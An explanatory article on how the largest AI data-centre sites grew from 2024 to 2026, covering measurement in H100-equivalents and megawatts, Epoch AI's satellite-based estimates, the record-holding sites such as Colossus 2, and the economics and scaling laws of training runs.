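# Why AI companies compete for GPU capacity and power: how the largest clusters grew from 2024 to 2026

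## What an AI cluster is and how its size is measured

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, run them on specialised chips in very large data centres. In September 2024, the largest site held about 100,000 of these chips. By late November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1,475,000 chips of the 2024 type and an electrical capacity of 1,246 megawatts for the computers alone. Chips and power in such quantities are scarce, and AI companies compete for both. Comparing their sites requires care with units, because one site can be larger than another by one measure and smaller by a different one.

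### From a chip to a site

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind current AI. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which include, from oldest to newest, the H100, B200 and B300. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed right beside the accelerator, supplies data fast enough to keep it running.

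An accelerator needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory, storage and an operating system, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US commission's guide for Congress. A server typically holds four or eight accelerators, and servers sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia fits 72 B300 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors into one rack, the GB300 NVL72. By the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the processors in the previous version of that rack used more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in a data centre that does no AI work.

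A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job. A site is one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips under one owner or operator. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network joins them. A site may therefore hold one or more clusters and run many unrelated jobs at once. Companies use the words more loosely. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Anthropic's model Claude was running on one million Trainium2 chips in a project called Rainier. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the project covered locations in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, so the million chips were spread across several sites.

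The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The training program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

In both cases the model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a new round of computation. The work of serving users therefore grows with the number of tokens they request, which is why AI companies often charge by the token.

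### Chips, H100-equivalents and watts

The simplest measure of a site is the number of accelerators in it. Companies like to announce this number, and it is a poor guide, because a new accelerator may do four times the work of another that is still in use. Analysts therefore convert chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

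"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this format because, as far as the group knows, most training runs for the most advanced models use it. The divisor comes from Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, which lists 3,958 trillion operations per second "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros in suitably prepared data. Most work cannot use that mode, and without it the chip runs at half that speed.

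The other common measure is electrical power. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million, and a gigawatt (GW) a billion, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. IT power is the capacity that the computing hardware needs, including its network and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment:

Facility power = IT power × overhead ratio

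Unless it has better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes that the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. IT power also covers more than the GPUs. In Epoch AI's breakdown for recent Nvidia hardware, a server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and all the IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. With a facility ratio of 1.4, a site needs 2.44 times the power of its GPUs, so the GPUs account for about two-fifths of the total.

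### A worked example

Stargate Abilene is a site in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, raises the site's B300 count from 201,600 to 302,400 in its entry for 1 November 2026. The same entry raises computing capacity from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and IT power from 618 to 824 MW. The increase is 100,800 chips, 255,000 H100-equivalents and 206 MW, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents and 2.0 kW per chip. The figure of 2.5 agrees with Nvidia's specification, as expected. Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips. Dividing by 72 and halving the result to adjust for sparsity gives 5,000 trillion per chip, which is 2.53 times the H100's figure.

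The log entry from the day before added 100,500 of Google's TPU v7 chips at Lake Mariner, a site in New York State that Anthropic probably uses. These chips added 234,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and 168 MW of power, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents and 1.7 kW per chip. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak speed of 4,614 trillion operations per second, which also works out to about 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip. The two additions had almost the same number of chips but differed by 9% in computing capacity and by more than 20% in power.

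The first seven buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, hold nearly 500,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the buildings' computing capacity at the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and their power capacity at 398 MW.

| Accelerator and site | H100-equivalents per chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
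| Nvidia B300, Abilene | 2.5 | 2.0 kW | 1.24 |
| Google TPU v7, Lake Mariner | 2.3 | 1.7 kW | 1.39 |
| Amazon Trainium2, New Carlisle | 0.6 | 0.8 kW | 0.75 |

These ratios explain why Abilene is larger than New Carlisle by one measure and smaller by others. At 0.6 H100-equivalents per chip, New Carlisle had more than 1.1 million accelerators by March 2026, while Abilene has about 400,000 now. New Carlisle also has a quarter more IT power, at 1,037 MW. But Abilene has a quarter more H100-equivalents, at 1,019,000 compared with New Carlisle's 818,000.

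The figures for power per chip are less reliable than those for speed, which come from data sheets. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's chip count by dividing its IT power by an assumed power per chip, so dividing power by chips gives back much of that assumption. Other B300 sites appear to use more power per chip than Abilene. Meta's site at Aiken added about 27,200 B300s and 60 MW on 5 November, or 2.2 kW per chip. For Colossus 2, the power figure comes from a company disclosure. SpaceX, in the filing for its share listing, gave 220 MW for a group of 110,000 chips of the B300 generation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats this as server power, and adding the 14% for other IT equipment brings it to nearly 2.3 kW per chip. At that rate, Abilene's extra 206 MW would support about 90,000 B300s, a tenth fewer than in the log.

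An outside estimate provides a rough check for the TPU v7. Google says that 9,216 of these chips need nearly 10 MW, and XPU.pub, a site that covers processors, inferred from this that the bare chip uses about 1 kW. Multiplying by 1.74, Epoch AI's standard allowance for servers and network, gives about 1.7 kW per chip.

H100-equivalents measure only one kind of arithmetic, at its theoretical peak. Real jobs reach only part of that peak, a fraction engineers call utilisation. The unit also leaves out memory and other number formats. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from an industry research firm, lists the same 8-bit speed for the B300 and the B200. The B300's gains are in memory and in 4-bit arithmetic, where it reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second. A site that replaced all its B200s with B300s would therefore show no growth in H100-equivalents. The TPU v7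 has no built-in 4-bit floating-point format, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Since inference is more likely than training to use 4-bit numbers, H100-equivalents are a better guide to what a site can train than to how many users it can serve.

### How outsiders estimate a site

Most owners do not publish these figures, so outsiders have to work them out, helped by the fact that the cooling equipment is visible from above. In a modern AI data centre, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to machinery outside the building or on the roof. This machinery appears from above as rows of rectangular units with fans. The cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

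Epoch AI's analysts buy satellite images, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is needed because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

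Permits are the second kind of evidence. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application shows the number and size of the planned generators. Owners often install enough backup power to cover the whole site at its peak. This is becoming less common at the largest sites, so a generator count alone can be misleading.

The best evidence is a company's disclosed chip count. Multiplying it by the server power per chip and by 1.14 gives IT power without any need to look at fans. More often, the analysts must estimate the chip count from power, inferring the chip type from who owns the site and what that company was buying about three months earlier. Press reports sometimes indicate the chip type too. For example, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) lists an article suggesting that Fluidstack, which leases the buildings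 at Lake Mariner, will deploy Google TPUs there.

When several kinds of evidence exist, analysts can check them against one another. Six sources on Abilene gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At Colossus 2, the images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, which is close to the 210 MW that SpaceX's filing gave for the first group of chips there.

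At sites where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. More generally, Epoch AI says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time (this factor is unrelated to the overhead ratio of 1.4). For New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, that range is about 740 to 1,450 MW, which is wide enough to put its lead over Abilene in doubt.

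In one larger error, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building, which they recognised as impossible for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling to measure, so the New Carlisle estimate depends on finished roofs, permits, and a remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there. Some sites have not been found at all. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so "the largest site" means the largest known site.

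### Capacity, consumption and plans

All the power figures so far are capacities, meaning the most a site could draw with everything running at full load. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of that, because chips sit idle between jobs and equipment needs maintenance. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1,150 MW of facility power at the ratio of 1.4, and to an average draw of perhaps 690 to 920 MW. A news report could correctly give any of these figures for the same site. Server load in AI data centres also repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Companies negotiate over capacity because the builder has to provide for the peak.

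Announced capacity describes the size a site is planned to reach when construction ends. New Carlisle's planned size is 1,925 MW, nearly double what was operating in November 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect the rest before early 2028. Some plans are never completed. OpenAI, for example, pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's review of the Stargate sites.

Even the status "operating" can rest on inference. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, but gave no date for the other two. The 1 November entry in the change log, used in the worked example, comes from comparing photographs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) bases the date on Building 8 looking in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, when Building 3 still needed about seven more months,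 so the timing of the last 206 MW is a reasonable guess.

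## How the largest sites grew from 2024 to 2026

Between September 2024 and late November 2026, the computing capacity of the largest known AI site rose almost fifteenfold, from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Five sites, with four different owners, were the largest at some point in that period. Colossus 2, now the largest, has about six times as many chips as the largest site of September 2024, and each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed.

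### The record holders

Epoch AI's series of record holders starts in August 2024 with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Three weeks later xAI, now called SpaceXAI, overtook it with Colossus 1 in Memphis, which opened with 100,000 H100s. The table covers the series to May 2026 and adds Epoch AI's later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest known site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Rise over previous record |
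|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | 25% |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | 100% |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 50% |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 23% |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 27% |
| 27 February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 4% |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 41% |
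| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 10% |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 46% |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 33% |

A different site became the largest six times between October 2025 and June 2026. Owners open a large site in stages, often a building or two at a time, so sites of similar size can overtake one another repeatedly. Meta is the only user of Prometheus, Anthropic uses New Carlisle, and OpenAI and Microsoft share Fairwater Atlanta.

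The exact order in those months is uncertain. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its dates to be within three months. By its estimates, Prometheus took the lead by 4% in February 2026 and lost it 24 days later, so it may never have led. The rise from 100,000 to more than a million is much larger than these errors.

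The largest site is also not necessarily the largest cluster. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report from 16 September 2025, still called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational single cluster. By then New Carlisle had been the largest site in Epoch AI's series for almost three months. Both can be right because Epoch AI counts all the chips at a site, whether or not they work together. Amazon was also slow to announce New Carlisle. *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (Converge Digest, 2025) reported the opening on 29 October, four months after Epoch AI's date for the first 300,000 H100-equivalents.

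### The five largest sites in late November 2026

These are the newest figures from Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Rank by computing capacity | IT power | Rank by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1 | 1,246 MW | 1 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2 | 824 MW | 3 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 3 | 1,037 MW | 2 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 4 | 676 MW | 4 |
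| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 5 | 636 MW | 5 |

The gap between Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is too small to be meaningful. Together the five sites have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28% of the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites in the database.

On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 behind it at 946 MW. Later that month, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 MW and 363,000 H100-equivalents, moving it ahead of New Carlisle. The 946 MW figure described the site in June, so SpaceXAI may have switched on some of the extra chips well before November.

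Abilene became the second-largest site but was never the largest. In Epoch AI's series, it had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of New Carlisle's total, and it passed a million after Colossus 2 did.

### How fast the record rises

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record holders. It took the logarithm of each record and drew the straight line that best fits those logarithms over time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same factor every year. The result is approximately:

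Record capacity = 93,000 H100-equivalents × 3.3^t

Here t is the number of years since 11 August 2024. At 3.3 times a year, capacity doubles every seven months.

Epoch AI says there are ten observations, but its published series lists only nine up to the end of May. A line fitted to those nine gives the same growth rate. Either way, the sample is small and each observation is an estimate. To test how much errors in the estimates matter, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. In each one, it randomly shifted the capacities and dates of all the sites, picked out the record holders again and fitted a new line. The growth rate was 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1 at the 95th, equivalent to doubling every ten months and every five months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, and it is not a formal confidence interval.

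Epoch AI's November estimate of 1.475 million H100-equivalents is a fair test of the formula, because the fit did not use it. In late November t was about 2.3, so the formula gives 1.43 million, which is 3% below the estimate.

The close match is partly due to timing, because the record rises in steps while the line rises smoothly. In mid-June, when Colossus 2 reached 1,112,000, the record was about a third above the line and near the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. In early November, with the estimate for Colossus 2 unchanged, the record was 17% below the line. The new figure gives no sign of a slowdown, but six months is too short to narrow the range of growth rates much. Starting from the line's value at the end of May, growth of 2.3 times a year would have led to about 1.2 million by late November, and growth of 5.1 times a year to about 1.8 million. Both are within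 a factor of 1.3 of the current estimate.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total capacity of AI chips from all the major designers has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, the same pace as the largest site. If both rates are right, the largest site has kept a roughly constant share of the world's AI computing. That share was about 3% in March 2026, based on New Carlisle's 690,000 H100-equivalents and the roughly 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

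### More chips and better chips

A site's capacity can grow because it has more chips or because each chip is faster:

Growth in capacity = growth in number of chips × growth in speed per chip

The split is easy to calculate for Colossus 2 because all of its chips seem to have the same value, about 2.53 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI believes that the site uses only B200s and B300s, which are both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia sells them packaged with its own CPUs as the GB200 and GB300. The first three stages below come from Epoch AI's record of the site. The November chip count is the site's capacity in H100-equivalents divided by 2.53.

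| Date | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | about 584,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, so the number of chips rose by a factor of 5.8 and the speed per chip by a factor of 2.53. Together, these account for the total rise of 14.75 times. Over the 27 months, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 2.2 per year and the speed per chip by about 1.5.

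The number of chips in this split is uncertain. For the first three stages, it comes from SpaceX's filing for its share listing, which describes two groups of 110,000 processors and a further expansion of at least 220,000. Epoch AI checked the expansion against satellite images and found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW, both a little below the 946 MW that the chip count implies.

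When New Carlisle became the world's largest site in March 2026, it had 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. That was over eleven times as many chips as Colossus 1 had when it opened, though each Trainium2 was slower than an H100. Amazon designs Trainium itself, so it could build the site without Nvidia's fastest chips.

Power grew less than computing capacity at the two Memphis sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists that site's IT power as 340 MW for its present mix of chips, which includes about 30,000 B200s. Subtracting about 2.2 kW for each B200 leaves nearly 1.4 kW for each of the older chips, so the first 100,000 H100s would have needed about 140 MW. Colossus 2 has nine times the power and almost fifteen times the computing capacity of those first H100s. More efficient chips saved a good deal of electricity, but the largest site's power needs still grew about 2.7-fold each year.

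### Growth from 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. It lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, compiled from company announcements, rankings of scientific supercomputers and a database of AI models. To count as an AI supercomputer, a system had to be on one continuous campus and at least 1% as fast as the fastest system at the time. The paper's growth rates are based on the 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating.

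The table compares their results with the change from Colossus 1 in September 2024 to Colossus 2 in November 2026. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Yearly growth factor | Ten fastest systems, 2019–2025 | Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 3.3 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 2.2 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 (1.5–1.7) | 1.5 |
| Power | 2.0 (1.6–2.2) | about 2.7 |
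| Hardware cost | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | no comparable figure |

Speed per chip grew at nearly the same rate in both periods. The number of chips grew faster in the recent period, and so did power. But the second column compares only two sites, and the studies measured different things.

Ownership of the leading systems has shifted from government to companies. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had 27,648 Nvidia chips and needed 13 MW of power. Companies owned less than 40% of the computing capacity in the data that year and about 80% in 2025. Public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and company systems by a factor of 2.7. All the record holders since 2024 belong to companies, so the company growth rate is the fairer comparison for them.

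The measured growth rate also depends on the number format. Pilz and colleagues measured speed in 16-bit arithmetic for their main result, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit. Over those years AI developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. When Pilz and colleagues used each company system's highest speed in any of the three formats, growth rose to 3.0 times a year, which is close to 3.3 and well inside Epoch AI's simulated range.

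The choice of systems has the opposite effect. Epoch AI follows only the largest site, while Pilz and colleagues fitted a line to new entrants to the top ten. Over the six years from Summit to Colossus 1, which led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips, the record rose a little more than fiftyfold, or only about 1.9 times a year. Summit was unusually large for its time, and Pilz and colleagues found several other systems from 2017 and 2018 well above the trend they fitted to later years. If their fit had begun a few years earlier, it would probably have given slower growth.

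The record has risen much faster since 2024 than it did between 2019 and 2025, but growth may have changed little for company-owned systems. The two explanations are hard to separate with the available data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They included about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They probably covered government machines better than company ones, and because government machines grew more slowly, this may have lowered the overall rate. The two studies are also not fully independent, since several of Pilz's co-authors worked at Epoch AI, which now maintains the data.

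### Company claims beside outside estimates

In September 2026, reports credited SpaceXAI with 1.44 million GPUs. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, described this as the total the company was approaching. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), gives Musk's breakdown:

| Part of the total | GPUs | Status in late September 2026, according to Musk |
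|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 | operating |
| Colossus 2, existing chips | 550,000 | operating |
| Colossus 2, three further groups of 220,000 | 660,000 | due by the end of December |
| Total | 1,440,000 | |

Even by Musk's own account, only 780,000 of these 1.44 million GPUs were operating, and the total covers two sites. The total is close to Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100-equivalents only by coincidence, because it is a number of chips and H100-equivalents are a measure of computing speed. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, the full 1.44 million GPUs would come to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

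Musk's chip count for Colossus 1 roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate of 276,000 H100-equivalents. The count consists of 200,000 older chips, at one H100-equivalent each, and 30,000 B200s, at 2.53 each. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's estimate draws on company disclosures about the site.

Musk's figures for Colossus 2 are higher than Epoch AI's. He said 550,000 chips were operating in September, when Epoch AI's record showed 440,000. His schedule added 220,000 at the end of September and another 220,000 at the end of November, which would have brought the site to 990,000. Epoch AI's late November estimate corresponds to about 584,000.

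Epoch AI's number is probably closer for November, though it may have been too low in September. Epoch AI starts from a securities filing, where a false statement can have legal consequences, and checks it against cooling and power equipment. Musk has also announced milestones early. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, he declared that the site had reached 1 GW when Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's figure for the site's IT power did not pass 1 GW until the November revision. But satellite estimates can lag behind a site that adds chips every few weeks. For its August page on Colossus 2, Epoch AI relied on five high-resolution images, the latest from 23 June.

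Musk's next forecast fits the lower estimate better. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, reported on 6 December that Musk expected Colossus 2 to roughly double its capacity from 1,246 MW within about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2.5 GW, enough for about 1.2 million Blackwell chips at the 2.1 kW per chip that Epoch AI's figures for the site imply. The September schedule ends at a similar number, 1.21 million. But if the site still had to double in December, it could hardly have had 990,000 chips at the end of November.

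Reported dates differ as well as sizes. According to xAI's page *Our gigafactory*, doubling Colossus 1 to 200,000 GPUs took 92 days, which would put completion in early December if counted from 2 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, eleven weeks later. Part of the gap may come from whether each source counts the expansion as finished when the chips were delivered, switched on or working as one cluster. xAI's page also gives two different chip counts, 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another. Pilz and colleagues thought the expanded site probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s.

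### How much of the world's computing the tracked sites hold

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it began with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By the end of March 2026, it covered 26%. Epoch AI calculated that share by dividing the 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the operating sites in the database by the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold through 2025, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, put the share at roughly 27% in July, when the database had more than 60 sites. By early December, Epoch AI's estimate had risen to 46%. Much of the rise came from adding sites to the database, so it does not show that computing is moving into giant sites.

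Incomplete coverage affects the record of the largest sites less than it affects estimates of total capacity. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, and a site with a million H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment and power lines that are hard to hide. Still, Epoch AI thinks its series of record holders probably misses at least one, most likely outside the United States, where it has searched less. This uneven search also makes comparisons between regions weaker. Winer calculates that all the known AI sites in the European Union together have less capacity than Colossus 2, but sites that haven't been found could change that comparison.

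Most of the computing outside Epoch AI's database is probably in smaller data centres, because the database generally includes only sites with a planned IT power of about 100 MW or more. Some of these smaller centres must serve users. SpaceXAI has served users from outside its largest site. Before Colossus 2 opened, Musk said that Colossus 1's 230,000 GPUs were training Grok, the company's language model, while cloud providers handled inference. In the statement, quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, he did not name the providers or say how many chips they used.

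None of the five largest sites is known to be mainly a serving site. Amazon's chips at New Carlisle both train and run Claude, according to Converge Digest. Musk said the first 550,000 chips planned for Colossus 2 were for training, but by August 2026 SpaceXAI shared the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's capacity. The same chips can switch from training to serving when a customer or priority changes, and satellite images would not show the switch.

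## Why training and research need more chips

A company with more chips can finish a given training run sooner, or do a larger run in the same time. The arithmetic is simple:

Training operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is:

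100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

A site with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2 in late November 2026, could do about 5 × 10^27 operations in the same 100 days, or finish the smaller job in a week. This assumes that one run uses the whole site, but SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies.

The result depends heavily on utilisation, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. This range is for the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to good results. The paper assumes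 5–20% for this stage in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. At 10%, the 100,000 chips would do only about 0.9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

The cost of a run is its chip-hours multiplied by the rental price. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu use, the smaller run would cost $360 million to $720 million and the larger one roughly $5 billion to $11 billion.

### Why companies add chips instead of training for longer

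The 100,000 H100s could also do 5 × 10^27 operations, but they would need four years. By then the model would be far out of date, since anyone who started later would have had better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the trade-off in *The Longest Training Run*. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date, and has to settle on its chips and methods when the run starts. A longer run has more time but starts with older technology:

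Effective computation ∝ L × e^(−gL)

L is the length of the run in years, and g is the rate at which the power of newly started runs grows. The expression is largest when L = 1/g. If a company's capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, like that of the largest site, g is 1.19 and the best length is ten months. Improvements in methods shorten it further. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Adding this rate of improvement to g reduces the best length to between five and six months.

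Stopping earlier loses little. A run half as long as the best length still achieves 82% of the maximum, and the company can sell the model, or learn what went wrong with it, almost three months sooner. Companies can add chips or change methods partway through a run, so the exact lengths are only a guide. Still, Sevilla and colleagues concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months were unlikely to make sense.

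This limit matters because the computation used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the computing power of the leading machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training computation has grown by a factor of 4–5 a year since 2010, compared with 2.5 a year for the leading systems since 2019. Longer runs, higher utilisation, lower-precision arithmetic and using more of each system can all help close such a gap, but these options eventually run out, and developers then need more or faster chips.

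### What more computation buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computation behind it. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula:

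Loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No amount of computation can bring the model's prediction error, called its loss, below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable.

If a company divides its computation optimally between model size (N) and training data (D), the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to computation^−0.15. Ten times the computation cuts that part by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the computation. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found errors in the original fit, and in their corrected version halving it takes about 50 times the computation. Both versions predict steeply diminishing returns. By the original formula, going from 3.4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 operations lowers the loss from 1.78 to 1.75, which raises the typical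 probability of the correct next token from 16.9% to 17.4%. These figures are extrapolations, because even the smaller of these runs is nearly 600 times larger than the largest in the DeepMind study.

An improvement of half a percentage point may be worth several billion dollars, because customers pay for finished work and small improvements per step can matter a great deal in a long task. If each step of a 1,000-step task succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.95% raises the rate for the whole task to 61%. These numbers are invented, and no scaling law for loss gives the real ones, which is the main reason people can agree on the scaling law and still disagree about whether a larger run is worth its price.

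In 2025, some of the growth in training computation moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably needed less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in pretraining. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more.

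Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns, but they follow a different pattern. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training recipe raise the ceiling, while others only help a model reach it sooner. With a stable recipe, early results predicted the rest of a run well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, was more pessimistic. OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, showed that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason a hundred times longer before answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. If that holds for newer models, extra chips may improve performance more when used to answer questions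 than when used for training.

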